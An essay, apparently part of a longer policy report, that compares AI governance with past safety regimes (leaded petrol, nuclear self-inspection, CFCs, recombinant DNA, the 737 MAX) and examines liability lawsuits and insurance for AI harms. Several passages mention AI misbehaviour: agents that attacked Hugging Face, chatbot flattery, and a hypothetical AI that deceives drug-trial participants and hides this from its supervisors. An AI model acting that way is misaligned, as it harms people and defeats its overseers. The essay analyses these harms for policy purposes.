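In the 1970s, Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency power over air pollution, and carmakers began to fit catalytic converters to meet its limits on other exhaust gases. Lead ruins a converter, so the car industry now needed unleaded petrol. General Motors had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, so it no longer profited from the lead additive.

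The agency also limited lead in petrol for older cars, on health grounds. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) say they drafted the 1973 rule soon after finishing their studies, because nobody else was available. Industry representatives warned that it might endanger up to 50 refineries. In the end, one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule. The manufacturers fought the rule in court until 1976 and lost.

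Before leaded petrol was phased out, nearly all young American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The share above that level fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Bridbord and Hanson acknowledge that removing lead from paint and food contributed, but blood lead levels closely tracked the amount of lead in petrol, both in the United States and in other countries.

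The rest of the world took much longer. In 1986 Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes advertisements that Octel, a maker of the lead additive, ran in New Zealand in the 1990s, likening high-octane unleaded petrol to asbestos and cigarettes. In 2002 drivers in 117 countries could still buy leaded petrol. Octel, by then renamed Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian and Iraqi officials to keep buying its product.

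Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, 98 years after it first went on sale. UNEP cites an estimate that the bans save 1.2 million lives a year, though this is a calculation, not a count of deaths. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Why some products became safer sooner

| | Steam boilers | Cars | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main victims | Passengers, crews and factory workers | Mostly buyers and their families | Everyone, especially children |
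| Could people see and trace the harm? | Yes, immediately | Yes, immediately | Only with blood tests and years of research |
| Was there a safer substitute? | Better pumps and stronger boilers | Belts and stronger cars | Alcohol, benzol and better refining |
| What helped most? | Better engineering, then inspections with real tests | Federal standards, belt laws and crash ratings | Legal limits, and converters that lead would ruin |

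Buyers did the most to make products safer when they were protecting themselves and could tell which product was safer. Car buyers always had that motive, but they had no reliable comparisons until crash ratings were published. Buyers of leaded petrol had neither the motive nor the comparisons. Better information would probably not have been enough to change what they bought, because a person who switched fuels would still have breathed almost the same air.

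Insurers helped when the damage was obvious and fell on their own customers. When a boiler burst, it was clear what had happened and who would claim. Leaded petrol lowered children's intelligence, but an oil company's insurer would not have faced similar claims, because nobody could trace the lead to a particular company's petrol.

A safer substitute was not enough by itself. Oil companies could have used alcohol instead of lead in gasoline from the beginning, but they had no reason to until lawmakers limited lead. The substitutes made those limits affordable, so the predicted mass closure of refineries never happened.

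Laws failed when nobody properly checked compliance, as with the 1838 steamboat law. They also failed when they covered only what companies sold and not how people used it, as when carmakers had to install seat belts but people didn't have to wear them. Laws were easier to pass when part of the industry stood to gain, as some steamboat owners did in 1852 and carmakers did when they needed unleaded petrol.

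AI poses all of these problems at once. A chatbot that gives its buyer bad legal advice is like an unsafe car, since the buyer suffers and can learn to choose better. An agent that breaks into another company is like a boiler that explodes on a crowded dock, since it harms people who didn't buy it. Flattery from a chatbot is like lead, because the harm is gradual and reaches people who are not customers.

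### Where the comparison with AI fails

The harm from these earlier products was spread across many small cases. Between 1831 and 1860, 261 boiler explosions on the western rivers killed an average of 11 people each. Engineers could study the wrecks and build the next boiler differently, and Congress could see that its first law was too weak and write another. Lead did not cause sudden accidents among the public, but researchers could compare children who had absorbed more of it with those who had absorbed less.

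Many AI harms are also small, and developers do learn from them. OpenAI rewrote its rules for handling alerts after the attack on Hugging Face. But if a developer lost control of a very powerful AI system, or someone used one to start an epidemic, the first disaster could be so bad that no one would have a chance to apply the lesson. Small accidents may give little warning of such a disaster, since some faults appear only in rare situations.

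There may also be too little time. Congress took 14 years to replace its first steamboat law, and American regulators took 50 years to limit lead in petrol. The dangerous period in Gan's race lasts 18 months. But AI developers can correct any model on their own servers for every user at once, while old cars stay on the road for years.

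## When have whole industries held back or policed themselves?

Boilers, cars and petrol became safe largely because governments stepped in, which took decades. Competitors can sometimes act faster by agreeing on rules among themselves. American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate within nine months of an accident, and molecular biologists stopped some of their riskiest experiments before anyone got hurt. But chemical companies that promised to police themselves cut pollution no faster than those that didn't.

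### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The building around it contained most of the radioactive material, but the accident hurt every company that owned a reactor. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the official report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, attributes more than three decades without growth in American nuclear power to the public reaction.

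Well-run utilities suffered along with careless ones. Suppose 50 utilities each own a nuclear plant worth $2 billion, and another accident anywhere would lead the government to close every plant. If the worst-run plant has a 1% chance of an accident each year, that risk costs each of the other 49 utilities an expected $20 million a year, so they have good reason to pay someone to inspect a plant they don't own. Rees named his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this predicament.

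Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a presidential panel recommended that the nuclear industry create what became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO then writes a report, the utility replies in writing on each point that needs improvement, and the next team checks whether the utility made the changes it promised, according to the *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) between INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants. Regulators may read the reports, but the public may not.

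A bad rating embarrasses a utility's chief executive, because INPO shares the ratings with the heads of the other utilities at a private meeting. It also costs the utility money, because the insurer that the utilities jointly own considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The regulator leaves INPO to get most problems fixed, but the regulator can close a plant if a utility ignores INPO.

INPO needed this threat. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter about the operating company's management to the company's directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

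After more than 100 interviews, Rees concluded that self-regulation had transformed an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. Plants also became more reliable, with output rising from less than 60% of capacity in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. But every operator joined INPO and the government tightened its own rules at the same time, so nobody can separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

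INPO also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Greenpeace cites this near miss as a failure of INPO, and objects that the public can't see INPO's work. The regulator also missed the danger, and had let the plant postpone the inspection that uncovered the damage.

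INPO's inspections could work without the public paying attention to them, but utilities joined INPO because they feared how the public would react to another accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives protesters more credit, arguing that any safety culture the industry had began with activists who learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants.

Most utilities also had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers to a rival when they closed a reactor for repairs or told another utility how to avoid a fault. AI developers don't have this protection.

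### The chemical industry's promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash finds that American trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that citizens or governments already distrusted, such as chemicals.

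In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme included more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, outside checks were not required, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

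*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked by following 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The facilities had to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 of the chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

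Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they did not improve faster afterwards. They improved more slowly in two of the four main analyses. In the other two, which allowed for lasting differences between individual firms or facilities, the gap was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore describe the evidence that members improved more slowly as weak, and are more confident that membership did not help.

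The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but the cuts sped up mainly among non-members. In one analysis, the average yearly reduction after 1990 grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, heavy polluters could avoid some scrutiny by joining.

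The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. They may also have made progress on things King and Lenox did not measure, such as preventing accidents. Still, a company under pressure to clean up could get much of the reputational benefit just by signing.

King and Lenox think it matters that there were more chemical companies than nuclear operators, that they competed harder, and that no regulator backed their programme. Competition law also limits how far a trade association can punish its members. By 2002, the chemical association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective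 programmes rely on outside pressure, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check their members.

#### Standards written by a lobbyist

The American oil industry had a similar problem before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling while also lobbying against stricter regulation. An industry representative told the Oil Spill Commission that the standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The government then adopted many of these standards as law.

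From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies operated in both. These companies knew how to work more safely, and they did so where regulators expected it.

After the disaster, the commission considered an oil industry version of INPO that might share its evaluations with insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). In 2011 the industry created a Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute.

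### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but disputed the evidence for more than a decade.

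Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other gases and simple pumps worked well, but refrigerators needed new chemicals. DuPont began looking for some in the 1970s but cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would have cost more than CFCs, so a manufacturer that switched alone would have had higher costs than its rivals without making a better refrigerator.

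In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. The next year DuPont supported international limits, for commercial as well as scientific reasons. If the United States acted alone, foreign producers could take DuPont's sales, while a worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes that the company was well placed to make.

In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify stopping production. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. It could afford to because CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

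Governments later strengthened the treaty, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a producer gained little by moving to one of them. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to switch. Cheating is hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists detected new emissions of a banned CFC. They later traced much of them to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

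DuPont's change of position helped governments strengthen the rule, but the company did not stop making CFCs on its own in the 14 years after the first warning. It changed its position once it had something else to sell and expected its competitors to face the same limits.

### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

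In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins or for new antibiotic resistance. No one is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

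Only a few laboratories had the skills and materials for these experiments, and the scientists in them knew one another. They relied on the same journals and funders, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. The pause was also easy to accept, since it lasted seven months, covered a small part of their work and cost hardly anyone money. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was founded later, in 1976.

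Berg himself doubted that this would work in a commercial field. He wrote in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated the work. Company researchers already dominate work on AI.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Airline passengers care about safety, and regulators check every new aircraft design. This worked well for decades. According to the Oil Spill Commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The commission also praised an arrangement that let Boeing engineers approve some technical data on the government's behalf.

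In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, announced a version of its A320 that used much less fuel. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011 it decided to put bigger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because this was quicker.

The new engines changed how the plane handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it. Boeing wanted to tell airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training for the new model. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

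In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The American regulator then estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the fix. Regulators grounded the model worldwide only after a second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 people in March 2019. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

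Passengers could not have avoided this by choosing carefully, because they could not see the fault. The airlines that chose the plane had a reason to want less pilot training. Boeing's managers were in immediate danger of losing American Airlines as a customer, while a crash probably seemed remote to them. The accident did not threaten the whole industry, since passengers could blame Boeing and airlines could buy from Airbus.

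Boeing's case also shows the danger of letting a company's employees do the regulator's checking. The US Navy's submarine programme separates technical approval from management, so managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. The Navy used to lose a submarine about every three years outside combat, but it has not lost one certified under this system since creating it in 1963. Unlike Boeing, however, the Navy does not risk losing customers to a competitor.

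### Technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts, a research group, has collected cases in which people held back from a valuable technology because of the harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three it has investigated:

- **Geoengineering.** Reflecting sunlight back into space might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
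- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have banned it or made it very expensive to build, at a cost that can reach tens of billions of dollars a year.
- **Infecting volunteers to test vaccines.** This might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

These cases show that people sometimes hold back from a technology despite its large potential benefits. We can't tell from them how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found its cases by brainstorming and asking people for examples of restraint. If people had resisted 3 dangerous technologies and rushed ahead with 300, a search like this would still turn up the 3. AI Impacts' longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes CFCs and human genetic engineering, but the group has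 not investigated those two cases.

The group's own biggest doubt is whether anyone gave up much profit. A drug company that finished its covid vaccine a month earlier might not have earned much more, even if that had saved thousands of lives. AI developers expect to keep a larger share of the value they create, so they have more to lose by holding back.

Restraint can also collapse quickly if it depends on a small community. Geoengineering was a taboo subject among climate scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Where restraint has lasted, as with nuclear power, laws and much of the public have usually supported it. Restraint is not always wise. AI Impacts thinks that excessive fear of nuclear power has caused thousands of deaths a year, partly because other power stations pollute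 the air.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

The table compares four of the industries above with AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care | CFC producers | DNA researchers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | At the frontier |
| Shared fate | Strong | Reputation only | Limited | Reputation and funding | Mainly in a catastrophe |
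| Outside inspection | Yes | No | Yes, by measuring the air | Informal | Just beginning |
| Sanctions | Higher premiums or closure | Never used | National laws and trade limits | Rejection by journals and funders | Few |
| Safer substitute | Better-run plants | Varied | Yes | Weakened bacteria | For some hazards |

The DNA researchers came closest to restraining themselves without public pressure or a law, and they had the least money at stake. The other two successes, with nuclear operators and CFC producers, needed governments. Both groups had large businesses to protect, and they cooperated when a regulator or treaty could constrain the companies that didn't.

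Of the conditions that help an industry police itself, AI developers best meet the one of having few companies. Only a handful can train a frontier model, fewer than the utilities that founded INPO. But they work in rival countries, and an American institute like INPO could not inspect a Chinese developer without its consent. Open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 are also close behind the leaders.

A catastrophe would hurt all AI developers, but a smaller accident at one company can help its competitors. The export controls of June 2026 blocked two Anthropic models and left Anthropic's rivals free to sell theirs. A government could change this by announcing that it would suspend frontier training at every company after a serious accident at any one of them. Developers would then have a reason to inspect each other, as nuclear operators do, but they would also have a stronger reason to hide accidents.

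METR and Redwood Research have examined OpenAI's internal systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators in. But no institute inspects every AI developer against the same standard and then returns to check that the developer has fixed any faults. AI development may also be harder to monitor than a nuclear reactor. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model can look much like one updating a search engine.

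Sanctions are the weakest point. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. The competition laws that restrained the chemical association might also stop developers from punishing a member for going too fast, so developers would probably need a government's permission.

AI developers have safer substitutes for some practices, such as filters that cost little to run, but not for building more capable models quickly. Refrigerator buyers wanted cold food and did not care which chemical kept it cold, so DuPont could replace the dangerous one and keep its customers. AI customers pay for capability, and greater capability is a large part of what makes frontier models dangerous. A developer that agrees to slow down has nothing equally attractive to sell them in the meantime.

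## Can lawsuits and insurance make unsafe AI too expensive?

AI developers have few ways to punish a careless competitor, but the people it harms can sue. If courts make developers pay for the damage, even managers who care only about profit have a reason to prevent it. Insurers can strengthen that reason by charging careless firms more or refusing to cover them.

### When a firm has to pay for the harm it causes

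Courts mainly use two rules to decide who pays for an accident. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI to a pet tiger. An owner whose tiger bites off a neighbour's hand has to pay even after taking reasonable precautions, because keeping a tiger is abnormally dangerous.

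Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected cost is $500 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for all the damage would spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a developer worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. It would turn down a safeguard that cost $150 million a year, even if the safeguard removed the risk completely.

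*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that firms that can't pay everything a court might order spend too little on precautions and take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. In one example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence. Suppose a safeguard costs the $10 billion developer $80 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. Under strict liability, the safeguard cuts the developer's expected payment from $100 million to $50 million, a saving smaller than its cost. Under negligence, a developer that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so it saves the full $100 million and has reason to buy the safeguard.

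However, a court can only expect safeguards that it knows about. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence would hold developers to well-established practices, while strict liability would also reward them for finding new ones. Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, but Weil would rather subsidise AI's benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for the harm.

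The largest AI developers could pay for many accidents. Shavell's problem is worst for small companies, which may still release dangerous models, and for disasters so large that nobody could pay.

### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation.

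In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

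Even a $2 billion award is enough only if every company that takes this risk has a near miss and loses in court. If only one in ten does, each company expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion in each successful case, which many developers couldn't pay.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

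Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen is harder still. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least know how the system had failed. But the jury's guess would directly determine the award. If the jury put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung doubt that court rulings can keep up with AI, and think some developers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit. In reply, Weil suggests that legislators set the rules in advance and require more insurance for more dangerous models. Under this proposal, a developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer or its investors to cover the risk.

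The proposal also depends on small accidents coming before large ones, because after a catastrophe there may be no developer to pay damages and no court to order them. Weil concedes that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, a system trained never to deceive drug-trial participants might still deceive people when more was at stake. He would therefore award punitive damages only if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but courts would have trouble applying it while researchers still struggle to tell whether a fix addresses the underlying problem or only the particular failure.

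### The lawsuits over chatbots

By September 2026, one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, according to FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*. In most of the prominent cases, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to a death.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve of these suits. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The families were still fighting these cases when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December.

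One of the twelve is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed his improper use of the chatbot and said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Cause is hard to prove in such cases because the family has to show that the chatbot made a difference to someone already in distress.

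Even so, the Raine suit changed OpenAI's behaviour before any verdict. The company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, although Thubron reports that OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month later.

#### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue, and OpenAI's investors are among the defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). Suing investors is in line with Shavell's suggestion to extend liability to people who can control a firm and have money of their own. But the judge decided only that the two cases were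 different enough for both to go ahead, and did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame.

A larger group of suits concerns the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account had recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for alerting them.

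In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI argues that the Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech and that it had no duty to warn the police. California psychotherapists can have a duty to protect people from a dangerous patient, but OpenAI's lawyers say neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge agrees, OpenAI could escape these negligence claims even if it handled the account carelessly.

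The suits have already made information public. On 3 December the judge ruled that most of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT belong in the public record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had asked to keep them sealed.

OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It first asked in October, then again in November after the plaintiffs amended their claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

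State governments may be harder than families to deter from suing, since they don't have to prove what caused a particular death. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

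The awards alone may not deter a large developer. If each of the nearly 100 cases ended in a $10 million payment, the total of about $1 billion would be less than a week of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Bad publicity, forced disclosure and the prospect of thousands more claims probably matter more.

### Is a chatbot a product?

American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even without proof of negligence, so AI developers argue that they don't sell a product. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as an online service that keeps changing, and *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a similar argument from Google.

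In May 2025 a Florida judge rejected a version of this argument from Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. A mother had sued the company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The judge let the case proceed, and Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The ruling is one trial judge's view and doesn't bind other courts.

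Free speech is a harder defence to overcome. FIRE, a free-speech group, cites the case of two people who relied on a mushroom guide that wrongly identified a poisonous species as edible. Both needed liver transplants, but an appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable. FIRE fears that developers facing broad liability would stop their models from answering useful questions, such as which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom.

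Plaintiffs can avoid part of this objection by suing over a system's design instead of the information it gives. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a child regardless of the content she saw (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction will be harder to draw for chatbots because a tendency to flatter users, for example, is part of a chatbot's design but appears only in the text it writes.

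#### The European rule

European law goes further than American law in treating software as a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products, including those that people use online. People do not have to prove negligence to claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal data.

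Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court can presume it. These rules should help families in cases like the Raines'.

The directive has large gaps. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It doesn't treat information as a product, so a developer might argue that a harmful answer is just information. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws.

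### Who pays when an agent attacks another company?

A company that suffers a break-in like Hugging Face's would generally have to show that the agent's operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to it. Showing that the agent had "gone rogue" probably wouldn't be enough, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts.

The alerts that OpenAI received in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face are the kind of evidence that could help such a claim. But this gives developers a reason not to monitor, since a developer that monitored nothing would have no ignored alerts for a claimant to find. Courts could remove that incentive by treating a lack of monitoring as careless in itself.

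The victim's cyber insurance may cover the damage, because typical policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The operator's insurance is less certain to pay, because many policies exclude intentional acts, and an AI agent's attack can look deliberate even if nobody at the company wanted it.

Insurers and their customers may also disagree about how many events an attack counts as. Suppose a policy pays up to $10 million per event, after the customer covers the first $1 million, and an AI agent's attack does $12 million of damage. The insurer pays $10 million if the attack counts as one event, but nothing if it counts as 12 events that each did $1 million of damage.

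### What insurers can do about safety

An insurer can charge more for higher risks, require certain safeguards, inspect its customers, or refuse to cover them. American boiler insurers made inspection central to their business, but these measures work only if the insurer can tell how careful a customer is.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them. When insurers can't, it tends to weaken precautions, which can make accidents more likely. A firm with $200 million in assets has a strong reason to train its staff well if an accident could cost it the full amount. If it buys a $1 billion policy and the insurer can't tell how well it trains them, it has less reason to do so. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear of this effect.

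An AI insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a filter or requires approval for risky actions. It would have more trouble checking whether staff take alerts seriously at night, or whether a model behaves differently outside a test. Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance would therefore work better for precautions that insurers can easily check.

#### Leaving AI out

Many ordinary business insurance policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall into this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

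In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what each one removes from a firm's general liability policy:

| Form | Harms from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, such as defamation |
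| CG 40 48 | Personal or advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products and completed work |

The insurer WR Berkley proposed going further by excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). Another insurer, AIG, sought permission for exclusions but told a regulator it had no plans to use them immediately.

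Insurers are especially worried that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million through an AI mistake. If the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer pays for about ten a year, or $100 million, and can set its premiums accordingly. But if all 1,000 firms use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year of the failure. The average cost is the same, but the insurer may go bankrupt before it has collected enough premiums.

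Insurance exclusions for AI can help or hurt safety. A firm that has to pay for accidents its AI agents cause has more reason to check what they do, provided it has money to lose. But it no longer has an insurer checking its work, and if it goes bankrupt, its victims may get nothing. The broker Marsh also warned insurers in October that exclusions would increase disputes about what their policies cover.

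#### New policies and the tests behind them

Some insurers now sell policies for AI, but the cover is small compared with what a large developer might owe. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run into tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. One of them, George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, said that the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no one offers it.

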